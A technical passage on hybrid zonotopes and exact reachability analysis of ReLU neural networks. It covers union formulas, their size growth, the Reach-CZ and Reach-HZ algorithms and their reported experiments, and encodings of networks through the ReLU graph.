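The last leaf is empty because three numbers between $-1$ and $1$ cannot add up to 4.

A hybrid zonotope is the union of its leaves. Each point $z$ of the set comes from some pair $(\xi^c, \xi^b)$. Since $\xi^b$ equals one of the $2^{n_b}$ possible vectors $\beta$, the same $\xi^c$ shows that $z$ lies in the leaf $Z_\beta$. Conversely, if some $\xi^c$ produces a point of $Z_\beta$, then the pair $(\xi^c, \beta)$ produces the same point in the hybrid zonotope. There are at most $2^{n_b}$ different pieces, and there may be far fewer, since leaves can be empty, coincide or lie inside one another. Every finite union of constrained zonotopes is also a hybrid zonotope, but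 proving this requires the formula for unions given below.

### The L in one description

Shifting the center cannot be enough to produce the L-shaped reachable set of the running example. If $A^b = 0$, all leaves are translates of one another, and no translate of a horizontal segment covers a vertical one. The binary factor has to enter the equations, as it does here:

$$G^c = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad G^b = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad c = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 \end{bmatrix},$$

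$$A^c = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad A^b = \begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The equations are $\xi_1 + \xi_3 = \beta - 1$ and $\xi_2 + \xi_4 = -\beta - 1$, where $\beta$ is the single binary factor.

For $\beta = 1$, the second equation is $\xi_2 + \xi_4 = -2$, which forces $\xi_2 = \xi_4 = -1$. The first is $\xi_1 + \xi_3 = 0$, so $\xi_1$ can take any value in $[-1, 1]$, with $\xi_3 = -\xi_1$. The points $(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\xi_1,\, 0)$ form the horizontal arm. For $\beta = -1$, the equations switch roles, so $\xi_1$ must equal $-1$, $\xi_2$ is free, and the points $(0,\, \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\xi_2)$ form the vertical arm. The corner $(0,0)$ belongs to both leaves.

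The factors $\xi_3$ and $\xi_4$ are slack factors, so the two equations are equivalent to the inequalities $\xi_1 \le \beta$ and $\xi_2 \le -\beta$. For either value of $\beta$, one inequality always holds and the other forces its factor to equal $-1$. The midpoint $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ would require $\xi_1 = \xi_2 = 0$ and hence $\beta = 0$, but $\beta$ must be $-1$ or $1$. If $\beta$ could take every value between $-1$ and $1$, the set would be the filled triangle.

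For one L, this description is no smaller than a list of the two arms, which needs only two generators and no equations. For $k$ independent copies of the network, however, $4k$ continuous factors, $k$ binary factors and $2k$ equations replace a list of $2^k$ stars. Any hybrid zonotope for this set needs at least $k$ binary factors. Choosing one of the two tips $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in every L gives $2^k$ points. No two of these points lie in the same leaf, because leaves are convex and the midpoint of the two points would be $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ in some L, which is outside that L. The set therefore needs at least $2^k$ leaves, and hence at least $k$ binary factors.

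### Operations and their costs

The formulas for constrained zonotopes need little change to work for hybrid zonotopes. Fixing the binary factors in a hybrid zonotope formula gives the constrained zonotope formula, applied to one leaf of each operand. The operations also distribute over unions. For example, the Minkowski sum of two unions is the union of the sums of all pairs of pieces, one from each union. A formula that is correct for every pair of leaves is therefore correct for the whole sets.

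A linear map $R$ with a shift $t$ changes only the generators and the center:

$$RZ + t = \langle RG^c,\; RG^b,\; Rc + t,\; A^c,\; A^b,\; b\rangle.$$

The Cartesian product $Z \times Y$, the set of all pairs $(z, y)$, puts both the generators and the equations of its operands in separate blocks, because each operand has its own coordinates. The Minkowski sum and the generalized intersection treat the columns of $G^b$ and $A^b$ just as they treat those of $G^c$ and $A^c$. In the generalized intersection, for instance, the equation that places $Rz$ in $Y$ becomes

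$$R\,(G^c_z\xi^c_z + G^b_z\xi^b_z + c_z) = G^c_y\xi^c_y + G^b_y\xi^b_y + c_y.$$

To intersect $Z$ with a half-space $h^\top x \le f$, one again adds a single slack factor $\eta$. Its interval has to be long enough for every leaf, so the length includes the binary generators:

$$s = f - h^\top c + \sum_i |h^\top g^c_i| + \sum_i |h^\top g^b_i|,$$

$$h^\top G^c\xi^c + h^\top G^b\xi^b + \tfrac{s}{2}\,\eta = f - h^\top c - \tfrac{s}{2}.$$

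As before, a negative $s$ means the intersection is empty. Cutting the L with $x_1 \le \tfrac12$ gives $s = \tfrac12$ and, after multiplication by 4, the single equation $2\xi_1 + \eta = -1$, which applies to every leaf. The equation restricts $\xi_1$ to $[-1, 0]$ in the leaf with $\beta = 1$, so only the left half of the horizontal arm remains. In the leaf with $\beta = -1$, where $\xi_1 = -1$, it sets $\eta = 1$ and the vertical arm stays whole.

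| Operation | Continuous factors | Binary factors | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map and shift | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Minkowski sum | both counts added | both counts added | both counts added |
| Cartesian product | both counts added | both counts added | both counts added |
| Generalized intersection | both counts added | both counts added | both counts added, plus one per row of $R$ |
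| Half-space intersection | one more | unchanged | one more |

None of these formulas requires a solver, and the step that takes the most computation is multiplication by $R$. The sum, product or intersection of two sets with $p$ and $q$ binary factors has $p + q$ binary factors and up to $2^p \cdot 2^q$ nonempty leaves.

### Unions

To form a union, one needs a new binary factor that selects one of the two sets. Trevor Bird and Neera Jain published such a formula in 2021. Its logic is easiest to follow for two nonempty constrained zonotopes $Z = \langle G_z, c_z, A_z, b_z\rangle$ and $W = \langle G_w, c_w, A_w, b_w\rangle$. Let $\sigma$ be the new factor, where $\sigma = 1$ selects $Z$ and $\sigma = -1$ selects $W$. The union consists of the points

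$$G_z\xi_z + G_w\xi_w + \tfrac{1+\sigma}{2}\,c_z + \tfrac{1-\sigma}{2}\,c_w$$

whose factors satisfy

$$A_z\xi_z = \tfrac{1+\sigma}{2}\,b_z, \quad A_w\xi_w = \tfrac{1-\sigma}{2}\,b_w, \quad |\xi_z| \le \tfrac{1+\sigma}{2}, \quad |\xi_w| \le \tfrac{1-\sigma}{2},$$

where the absolute values apply entry by entry. At $\sigma = 1$ the last condition freezes all factors of $W$ at zero. The equations of $W$ then read $0 = 0$, its center drops out, and the remaining conditions describe exactly $Z$. At $\sigma = -1$ the same happens with the roles exchanged.

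Every expression here is linear in the factors and $\sigma$, so the union fits the definition of a hybrid zonotope. Its center is $\tfrac12(c_z + c_w)$, and the generator of $\sigma$ is $\tfrac12(c_z - c_w)$. Two slack factors $u$ and $u'$ turn the bound on each entry $\xi$ of $\xi_z$ into equations:

$$\xi = u - \tfrac{1-\sigma}{2}, \qquad \xi = \tfrac{1-\sigma}{2} - u'.$$

When $\sigma = 1$, the constraints allow every $\xi$ in $[-1, 1]$. When $\sigma = -1$, they become $\xi = u - 1 \le 0$ and $\xi = 1 - u' \ge 0$, so $\xi = 0$.

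If the operands have binary factors, these cannot be zero, so the formula freezes them at $-1$. A frozen binary factor shifts the center and changes the equations, so the constants must cancel its effect. Zhang and Xu (2022) give these constants in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*. For example, the center becomes half the sum of $c_z + G^b_w\mathbf 1$ and $c_w + G^b_z\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, and the generator of $\sigma$ becomes half their difference. Bird and Jain again use two equations per factor. For a binary factor of $Z$, the single condition $\xi^b \le \sigma$ would be enough, and one of the two equations is redundant.

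The union thus adds one binary factor, plus two slack factors and two equations for every factor of either operand. Bird and colleagues add fewer slack factors and equations by freezing only factors with nonzero generators. A factor whose generator is zero, such as a slack factor from an earlier step, cannot move the point. It can stay free because it can still take its frozen value to satisfy the equations.

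The formula gives six continuous factors, one binary factor and four equations for the two arms of the L. The handmade version needs two fewer continuous factors and two fewer equations. In that version, an idle factor is held at $-1$, the lower end of its range, which takes one inequality instead of the two needed to hold it at the middle.

Adding one set at a time with the union operation proves the converse theorem, that every finite union of constrained zonotopes is a hybrid zonotope. But this is an inefficient way to build large unions, because each new union refreezes all the factors with nonzero generators that earlier unions froze. The number of slack factors therefore grows with the square of the number of sets.

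Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, avoid the repetition by uniting $N$ sets in one step. They let continuous factors range over $[0, 1]$ and binary factors over $\{0, 1\}$, which is an equivalent convention. Each set $i$ receives a binary indicator $z_i$, and the indicators must add up to 1. If set $i$ has $m$ factors, one equation controls all of them:

$$(\text{sum of the } m \text{ factors}) + m\,x_i = m\,z_i,$$

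where $x_i$ is a slack factor. For $z_i = 0$, a sum of nonnegative terms equals zero, so every factor is zero. For $z_i = 1$, the slack factor takes up whatever the other factors leave, and they are free. The original equations of the set have $b_i z_i$ on the right, and its center enters as $c_i z_i$. *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) lists a variant with a separate slack factor for each factor, which is longer but matters for the relaxations that solvers use.

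The size formulas give very different results for 16 parallelograms in the plane, each with two generators and no equations. The figures for Bird and Jain's formula assume that every switch has a nonzero generator, as it normally does.

| Construction | Continuous factors | Binary factors | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and Jain, adding one set at a time | 782 | 15 | 750 |
| Bird and Jain, merging in pairs | 356 | 15 | 324 |
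| Variant with a slack factor for each factor | 64 | 16 | 33 |
| Glunt and colleagues | 48 | 16 | 17 |

Four binary factors have 16 combinations, so they could in principle index 16 sets. These constructions instead use about one binary factor per set, and most combinations lead to empty leaves. For example, 15 binary factors have 32,768 combinations, of which 16 each describe a parallelogram.

Bird and Jain also gave a formula for the complement of a set within a bounded region. This helps when a specification describes the safe outputs but verification requires the unsafe ones. The complement includes its boundary. For a constrained zonotope with $n_g$ generators, the formula uses $2n_g$ binary factors, so the complement of the filled triangle, which has three generators, uses six.

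### Shared factors

Linear maps preserve the link between inputs and outputs, as they do for stars. Intersections also preserve it because they only append new factors. A single choice of factor values therefore determines both an input and its output, but a Minkowski sum discards this link.

The running example shows the difference. Its input satisfies $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = h_1 - h_2$, so in the factors of the L the input is $x = \tfrac12\xi_1 - \tfrac12\xi_2$. Now suppose that the network steers a system from the state $x$ to the state $x + u$, with the control input $u = h_2 - h_1$. Then $u = -x$, and the next state is 0 whatever $x$ was. Both $x$ and $u$ range over $[-1, 1]$, so the Minkowski sum of the two sets is $[-2, 2]$. With shared factors, the calculation is

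$$x + u = \left(\tfrac12\xi_1 - \tfrac12\xi_2\right) + \left(-\tfrac12\xi_1 + \tfrac12\xi_2\right) = 0,$$

which is exact.

Zhang and Xu apply the same idea to linear systems with a ReLU network as controller, where the next state is $A_d x + B_d\,\pi(x)$ and $\pi$ is the network. They add the generators of $A_d x$ and $B_d\,\pi(x)$ factor by factor. When an algorithm cuts a set in two and reunites the parts, the result contains two copies of the original factors, one of them frozen. Zhang and Xu let both copies contribute to $x$. The frozen continuous factors are zero, so they add nothing, and a constant cancels the contribution of the frozen binary factors. This works only if the union freezes every factor that affects $x$. The shortcut of leaving factors with zero generators free is unsafe here, because ReLU may have zeroed a factor's generator in the output while its generator in the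 input is still nonzero.

Generalized intersection can also link sets that have no factors in common. In *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) start from the graph of a function, the set of all its input-output pairs. They intersect the graph with the current set on the input coordinates and then project onto the output coordinates. The intersection equations keep only the pairs whose input is in the current set, so the projection yields exactly the outputs that this set can produce. The same method applies to ReLU networks because their graphs are also hybrid zonotopes, as Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2025) show in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*.

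### Linear growth and its condition

Hybrid zonotopes are named after hybrid systems, in which continuous quantities follow rules that switch between discrete modes. In a house with thermostats, for example, the room temperatures change continuously while the heaters turn on and off. Bird and colleagues model such systems with linear equations and inequalities in continuous and binary variables, and derive a closed formula for the exact set of states reachable in one time step. Each step adds the same number of factors and equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of steps. If each step adds $m$ binary factors, the set can have up to $2^{km}$ convex pieces after $k$ steps.

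The description grows linearly only if each step uses the previous set once. The operand sizes in the operations table are added together, so an operation that takes the same set as both operands doubles the size of the description. Cutting a set at a neuron's switching point and taking the union of the two parts has this effect, because each part contains all the factors and equations of the original set.

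## Splitting at each neuron, with the pieces kept apart or reunited

An exact algorithm that splits a set at a neuron's switching point can keep the two parts separate or combine them into one hybrid zonotope. Keeping them separate produces a list of constrained zonotopes, which works just like a list of stars. Combining them after every split produces a single object that grows faster than the list would.

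### A whole layer at once

Chung, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis*, derived a formula that passes a constrained zonotope through all the neurons of a layer in one step. They needed it for a training method with safety constraints. Let $\langle G, c, A, b\rangle$ be the set of pre-activations $z$ of $n$ neurons. A vector $u$ describes an activation pattern, with $u_j = 1$ if neuron $j$ is active and $u_j = 0$ if it is inactive. The points with this pattern satisfy $(1 - 2u_j)\,z_j \le 0$ for every $j$. Each condition is a half-space, so the formula applies the half-space intersection $n$ times and then sets the inactive coordinates to zero. With $D_u = \mathrm{diag}(u)$ and $S_u = I - 2D_u$, the piece for pattern $u$ is

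$$\left\langle [\,D_uG \;\; 0\,],\; D_uc,\; \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 \\ S_uG & \mathrm{diag}(d) \end{bmatrix},\; \begin{bmatrix} b \\ -S_uc - d \end{bmatrix} \right\rangle, \qquad d_j = \tfrac12\Big(\sum_i |G_{ji}| - (1-2u_j)\,c_j\Big).$$

Here $d_j$ is the coefficient $\tfrac{s}{2}$ of the slack factor in the half-space formula. One constrained zonotope becomes up to $2^n$ pieces, each with $n$ more generators and $n$ more equations, and the next layer can split every piece again.

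Most of these pieces are usually empty. Chung and colleagues' test network has two inputs and ten hidden neurons, which allow 1,024 patterns. Each neuron switches along a line in the input plane, and ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions. Unless some lines coincide or three of them meet at a point, at least 968 of the 1,024 pieces are empty. Chung and colleagues suggest solving a linear program for each piece after every layer to find and discard the empty ones.

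In the running example, both neurons switch at $x = 0$, so their lines coincide. The formula gives four pieces, each with three generators and two equations. Two of the pieces are the arms of the L, and the other two are both its corner. None is empty, so the test removes none of them.

The formula also assumes that the zonotope reaches both sides of every neuron's switching point. Suppose a layer has a single neuron whose pre-activation ranges from 1 to 3, so that $c = 2$ and $G = 1$. This neuron is never inactive, so the inactive piece should be empty. But the formula gives $d = -\tfrac12$ and the equation $\xi - \tfrac12\eta = -\tfrac32$, which has the solution $\xi = -1$, $\eta = 1$. The piece therefore contains the output 0, which the neuron cannot produce. The emptiness test keeps this piece because the smallest possible $\|(\xi, \eta)\|_\infty$ is exactly 1. A program can avoid the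 error by discarding every pattern for which some $d_j$ is negative.

### One neuron at a time

Zhang and Xu adapted the star algorithm to constrained zonotopes. Their method, Reach-CZ, computes exact reachable sets for neural feedback systems, in which a network computes the control input from the current state. Like the star algorithm, it bounds the pre-activations with linear programming and splits the set in two at every unstable neuron.

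The L shows that constrained zonotopes differ from stars only in notation. The pre-activations are $(x, -x)$, so the star's variable $\alpha$ and the first factor $\xi$ both equal $x$. The first neuron cuts this segment at $x = 0$. Where the star gains an inequality, the constrained zonotope gains an equation with a slack factor $\eta$. The results after the second neuron are below, with all variables between $-1$ and $1$.

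| Piece | Star | Constrained zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal arm | $(\alpha, 0)$ with $-\alpha \le 0$ | $(\xi, 0)$ with $-\xi + \tfrac12\eta = -\tfrac12$ |
| Vertical arm | $(0, -\alpha)$ with $\alpha \le 0$ | $(0, -\xi)$ with $\xi + \tfrac12\eta = -\tfrac12$ |

To produce only these two pieces, the algorithm has to bound the second neuron again after the first cut. The published version of Reach-CZ bounds all neurons of a layer once, before the first cut, so the second neuron keeps the range $[-1, 1]$. The algorithm then cuts both parts again, which adds two copies of the corner. In a layer like that of Chung and colleagues, with all ten neurons unstable, the published version produces 1,024 pieces unless a separate test removes the empty ones. Bounding each part again after every cut would usually leave at most 56 pieces, but it would require solving more linear programs.

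Each cut adds one generator and one equation to a piece. If the input set has $n_0$ generators, a piece has $n_0 + N$ generators after $N$ cuts. By this count, only the number of constrained zonotopes grows exponentially, though Zhang and Xu write that their order does too.

The closed-loop step is simple because cuts only append factors. Suppose the next state is $A_dx + B_d\,\pi(x)$, where $\pi$ is the network, and the current states form the set $\langle G, c, A, b\rangle$. If $\langle G_i, c_i, A_i, b_i\rangle$ is one piece of the network's output, the corresponding piece of the next reachable set is

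$$\big\langle A_d\,[\,G \;\; 0\,] + B_dG_i,\;\; A_dc + B_dc_i,\;\; A_i,\;\; b_i \big\rangle.$$

The zeros fill the columns of the slack factors, which do not affect the current state. For the next time step, Reach-CZ uses each piece as a new input set.

### Reuniting the parts after every cut

In their second method, Reach-HZ, which they presented at the American Control Conference in 2023, Zhang and Xu store the whole reachable set as one hybrid zonotope. The algorithm handles a layer in five steps:

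1. Apply the layer's weights and biases to the hybrid zonotope.
2. Find the smallest and largest value of every pre-activation over the whole set. Because the set has binary factors, each of these problems is a MILP.
3. Leave a neuron's coordinate unchanged if its lower bound is at least zero, and set it to zero if its upper bound is at most zero.
4. For an unstable neuron $j$, intersect the set with $z_j \ge 0$ and, separately, with $z_j \le 0$. Set coordinate $j$ to zero in the negative part.
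5. Form the union of the two parts and continue with the next neuron.

Every operation is exact, so the output is too. The input can be any hybrid zonotope, including a non-convex one. In an earlier paper, Zhang and Xu extended Reach-CZ to a union of constrained zonotopes by processing each one separately. They still present non-convex input as an advantage over Reach-CZ, which they say takes only a single constrained zonotope.

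For the L, the algorithm starts from the segment $(x, -x)$, which has one continuous factor. The first cut gives two parts, each with two continuous factors and one equation. Their union has 12 continuous factors, one binary factor and 10 equations. The second neuron is stable in each of the union's two leaves, active in one and inactive in the other, so its range over the whole set is still $[-1, 1]$. Bounding it again would not help, so the algorithm has to cut and reunite the set a second time. The final description of the L has 82 continuous factors, three binary factors and 78 equations, while the handmade description has four continuous factors, one binary factor and two equations.

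### How fast the description grows

Each union duplicates every factor and adds one binary factor, so a set with $n_b$ binary factors has $2n_b + 1$ after one unstable neuron. A set that starts with no binary factors has 1, then 3, then 7, and $2^N - 1$ after $N$ unstable neurons. Zhang and Xu give the same figure.

For the continuous factors, they state growth of order $4^N - 1$, and the conference version of the paper repeats this. Their union formula implies faster growth. Suppose the set has $n_g$ continuous and $n_b$ binary factors before the cut. Each part has $n_g + 1$ continuous factors, including the new slack factor. The union keeps the $2(n_g + 1)$ continuous factors of both parts and adds two slack factors for every factor of either part, which makes another $4(n_g + 1) + 4n_b$. The new count is

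$$n_g' = 6(n_g + 1) + 4n_b.$$

The same paper contains a second algorithm that pads the generators of the input set with copies and zeros until they line up with those of the output. The width it produces is also $6(n_g + 1) + 4n_b$. For an input set with $n_0$ continuous factors and no binary ones, the recurrence gives

$$n_g = \left(n_0 + \tfrac75\right)6^N - 2^N - \tfrac25$$

after $N$ unstable neurons. Before any reduction, the growth is therefore of order $6^N$.

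A rate of $4^N$ would be correct for a union formula that adds fewer slack factors. The variant listed in *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* adds one slack factor per factor instead of two, so the number of continuous factors increases from $n_g$ to $4(n_g + 1) + 2n_b$ at each unstable neuron.

The next table compares these counts when the input set is a two-dimensional box ($n_0 = 2$). The list contains all $2^N$ pieces, including empty ones.

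| Unstable neurons | Generators in the whole list | Binary factors, Reach-HZ | Continuous factors, Reach-HZ | Continuous factors with the leaner union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 118 | 56 |
| 3 | 40 | 7 | 726 | 240 |
| 5 | 224 | 31 | 26,406 | 4,032 |
| 10 | 12,288 | 1,023 | 205,583,974 | 4,192,256 |

So Reach-HZ's description of the reachable set is no more compact than a list. It uses about one binary factor per possible piece, although one per neuron would be enough to distinguish $2^N$ pieces. With ten unstable neurons, the 1,023 binary factors have about $9 \times 10^{307}$ combinations, of which at most 1,024 give nonempty leaves. The algorithm also keeps no list from which it could delete empty pieces, so their factors and equations stay in the description.

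Keeping the pieces separate and uniting them only at the end can produce a much smaller single hybrid zonotope. Zhang and Xu reject this approach because it takes many more unions than Reach-HZ and so produces a larger set. Their objection holds for a formula that joins two sets at a time, but a later formula by Glunt and colleagues unites a whole list in one step and adds only one slack factor per piece. For the 1,024 pieces in the last row of the table, it gives 13,312 continuous factors, 1,024 binary factors and 11,265 equations. Removing empty pieces beforehand would reduce all three numbers.

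### Two small experiments

Zhang and Xu tested Reach-HZ on two feedback systems. The first was a double integrator, a standard model of an object moving along a line. Its state is a position $p$ and a velocity $v$, its control input $u$ is an acceleration, and its next state is $(p + v + \tfrac12u,\; v + u)$. They took the controller from *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), which introduced Reach-LP, a faster but over-approximate method based on linear programming. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes what appears to be the same network. It has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons and was trained on the actions of a conventional controller that plans ahead by optimization.

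The initial set was a hybrid zonotope with two continuous factors and one binary factor. It consisted of two separate boxes, one with positions from 2.05 to 2.45 and the other from 2.55 to 2.95, both with velocities from $-0.2$ to $0.2$. Zhang and Xu compared six methods for computing the reachable sets over two time steps. Two of the other methods use semidefinite programming (SDP), a kind of convex optimization that is more computationally demanding than linear programming. The "partition" versions first divide the initial set into smaller parts. The error is the excess size of the computed set at the last step, relative to the exact set.

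| Method, fastest first | Error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 3.34 | 0.032 |
| Reach-HZ | none (exact) | 0.146 |
| Reach-CZ | none (exact) | 0.312 |
| Reach-LP with partition | 0.23 | 2.297 |
| Reach-SDP | 0.79 | 108.77 |
| Reach-SDP with partition | 0.33 | 5,222.91 |

Reach-LP was more than four times as fast as Reach-HZ, but its final set was more than four times as large as the exact one. Partitioning made Reach-LP far more accurate but slower than both exact methods. On a network this small, exact analysis was clearly worth the extra time.

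Zhang and Xu also checked whether the reachable sets intersect a star-shaped unsafe region. Reach-HZ needs one MILP per time step for this, and these took 0.016 seconds in total. The linear programs for the separate pieces of Reach-CZ took 0.063 seconds. But Zhang and Xu used different commercial solvers, Gurobi for the MILPs and MOSEK for the linear programs, so the difference may be due partly to the solvers.

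The second system was a four-dimensional model of lateral dynamics with a two-layer network as its controller. The initial set was a single box, and the test covered one time step. Reach-HZ took 0.062 seconds and Reach-CZ 0.110 seconds, again without error. The over-approximate version of Reach-CZ, which encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle, took 0.047 seconds and had an error of 0.20. A relaxed version of Reach-HZ, which according to Zhang and Xu returns the convex hull of the exact set, had an error of 0.08. It took 0.079 seconds, longer than the exact Reach-HZ, because it starts from the exact result and then simplifies it.

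Reach-HZ thus took about half as long as Reach-CZ in both tests. Zhang and Xu attribute this to Reach-HZ representing each reachable set compactly, as a single hybrid zonotope. That explanation is doubtful because, by the growth formulas, the hybrid zonotope is larger than the whole list even after one cut. A more likely reason is that Reach-HZ calls the solver less often, since it bounds each neuron once for the entire set, while Reach-CZ bounds it separately for every piece. When the problems are tiny, the fixed setup time for each call can exceed the time spent solving the problem.

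These times show very little about larger networks. If all ten neurons of the double-integrator controller had been unstable in the first time step alone, the hybrid zonotope would have had about 266 million continuous factors. A Python program could not build such a set in 0.146 seconds. Unless the implementation removed redundant factors along the way, only a few neurons can have been unstable, so the test involved little of the exponential growth. Zhang and Xu did not vary the size of the network, and they give neither the number of unstable neurons nor the size of the final sets. They also ran Reach-HZ for only two time steps. In their earlier paper, they ran Reach-CZ for five steps on the same model, starting from a single box, in 1.214 seconds.

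Hybrid zonotopes do not require the copying that this algorithm does. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* avoids it with an encoding whose size grows only linearly with the number of neurons. A compact encoding can still be hard to query. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) presents a verification tool that also encodes ReLU without splitting, and reports that the tool's hybrid zonotopes work only for small networks so far because the resulting MILPs are difficult to solve.

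## Encoding the network through the graph of the ReLU function

Reach-HZ copies the incoming set $Z$ at every unstable neuron because it intersects $Z$ with each of the two half-spaces $P_+$ and $P_-$ before taking the union, which gives $(Z \cap P_+) \cup (Z \cap P_-)$. Intersection distributes over union, just as $ab + ac$ equals $a(b + c)$, so one can also take the union first and then intersect with $Z$ once. The sets to unite are the two linear pieces of the ReLU function, written as pairs of an input $z$ and an output $\max(0, z)$.

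These pairs form the graph of the function. Over an interval $[-\alpha, \beta]$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive, the graph consists of two line segments. The segment from $(-\alpha, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ corresponds to an inactive neuron, and the segment from $(0, 0)$ to $(\beta, \beta)$ to an active one. A small hybrid zonotope can represent both segments, and its size does not depend on $Z$.

### Two descriptions of a single ReLU

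Two groups published such a description in 2023. In *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues use an interval $[-a, a]$ and start from the parallelogram with corners $(-a, 0)$, $(0, 0)$, $(a, a)$ and $(0, a)$. Its bottom edge is the inactive piece of the graph, and its right-hand edge is the active piece. A copy shifted by $(-a, -a)$ meets the parallelogram only along the bottom edge, and a copy shifted by $(a, 0)$ meets it only along the right-hand edge. The graph is therefore the intersection of the parallelogram with the union of the two copies.

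The two copies in that union have the same two generators and differ only in their centers, $(-a, -\tfrac{a}{2})$ and $(a, \tfrac{a}{2})$, so one binary factor with generator $(a, \tfrac{a}{2})$ switches between them without any equations. Intersecting the union with the original parallelogram adds two continuous factors and two equations, one per coordinate. The graph thus takes four continuous factors, one binary factor and two equations.

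Zhang and colleagues unite the two segments directly and arrive at the same size:

$$G^c = \begin{bmatrix} -\tfrac{\alpha}{2} & -\tfrac{\beta}{2} & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -\tfrac{\beta}{2} & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad G^b = \begin{bmatrix} -\tfrac{\alpha}{2} \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad c = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac{\beta}{2} \\ \tfrac{\beta}{2} \end{bmatrix},$$

$$A^c = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad A^b = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

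With $\sigma$ for the binary factor and $h$ for the output, the points of this set are

$$z = \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1 - \xi_2) - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\xi_1 + \sigma), \qquad h = \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1 - \xi_2),$$

and the equations are $\xi_1 + \xi_3 = 1 - \sigma$ and $\xi_2 + \xi_4 = 1 + \sigma$.

For $\sigma = -1$, the first equation becomes $\xi_1 + \xi_3 = 2$, which forces both factors to equal 1, so the second term of $z$ vanishes. The second equation becomes $\xi_2 + \xi_4 = 0$, which leaves $\xi_2$ free. This gives the active piece, where $z = h = \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1 - \xi_2)$ takes every value from 0 to $\beta$.

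For $\sigma = 1$, the second equation forces $\xi_2 = \xi_4 = 1$, so $h = 0$. The first leaves $\xi_1$ free, so $z = -\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\xi_1 + 1)$ ranges from $-\alpha$ to 0. This is the inactive piece. The choice of signs is a convention, and Ortiz and colleagues' version has the active piece at $\sigma = 1$.

The equations match those of the handmade description of the L, except for the signs of the continuous factors. The graph of a ReLU is a linear image of the L under the map $(p, q) \mapsto (\beta p - \alpha q,\; \beta p)$, which sends the horizontal arm to the active piece and the vertical arm to the inactive one.

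In the first version of their paper, from March 2023, Zhang and colleagues applied Bird and Jain's union formula without simplifying the result, so each ReLU took six continuous factors and four equations. For the published version, they used a reduction method from Zhang and Xu's earlier paper, which removed two redundant factors and two equations.

### From one neuron to the whole network

To carry a set through a hidden layer of $n$ neurons, the algorithm takes four steps:

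1. Apply the layer's weights and biases. The result is the set $Z$ of pre-activations $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$.
2. Form the Cartesian product of $n$ single-neuron graphs. Its coordinates come in the order $z_1, h_1, z_2, h_2, \dots$, so multiply by a permutation matrix that puts all the inputs $z$ before all the outputs $h$.
3. Take the generalized intersection of this product with $Z$ under the matrix $[\,I \;\; 0\,]$, which picks out the coordinates $z$. Only pairs whose input lies in $Z$ remain.
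4. Keep the coordinates $h$ and go on to the next layer.

Applying the output weights and biases to the set from the last hidden layer gives the reachable set. None of these steps needs a solver. Every step also keeps the factors of the input set, so stacking the rows that describe the input $x$ on top of those that describe the output gives the graph of the whole network, the set of pairs $(x, f(x))$.

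An implementer should check the permutation in step 2. Zhang and colleagues print a matrix that lists the even-numbered coordinates first, which would put the outputs before the inputs and make step 3 restrict the wrong half. Zhang and Xu (2026) print the same matrix in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*. Ortiz and colleagues give the correct order.

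The size follows from the formulas for the individual operations.

| Step, for a layer of $n$ neurons | Continuous factors added | Binary factors added | Equations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of the single-neuron graphs | $4n$ | $n$ | $2n$ |
| Intersection with the incoming set | 0 | 0 | $n$ |
| Keeping the outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Encoding a network with $N$ hidden neurons adds $4N$ continuous factors, $N$ binary factors and $3N$ equations to those of the input set. For each neuron, two equations describe its ReLU and the third links its pre-activation to the previous layer.

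In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik arrange the same calculation differently. They first form the Cartesian product of the input set and the ReLU graphs of all layers, with no connections between layers. They then intersect this product with $N$ hyperplanes, one for each equation that sets a pre-activation equal to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias. The hidden layers' weights and biases therefore appear only in these $N$ linking equations, and the other $2N$ equations are the same for every network of that size. This helps Chung and Kousik because they adjust the weights during training and need to know how the set responds.

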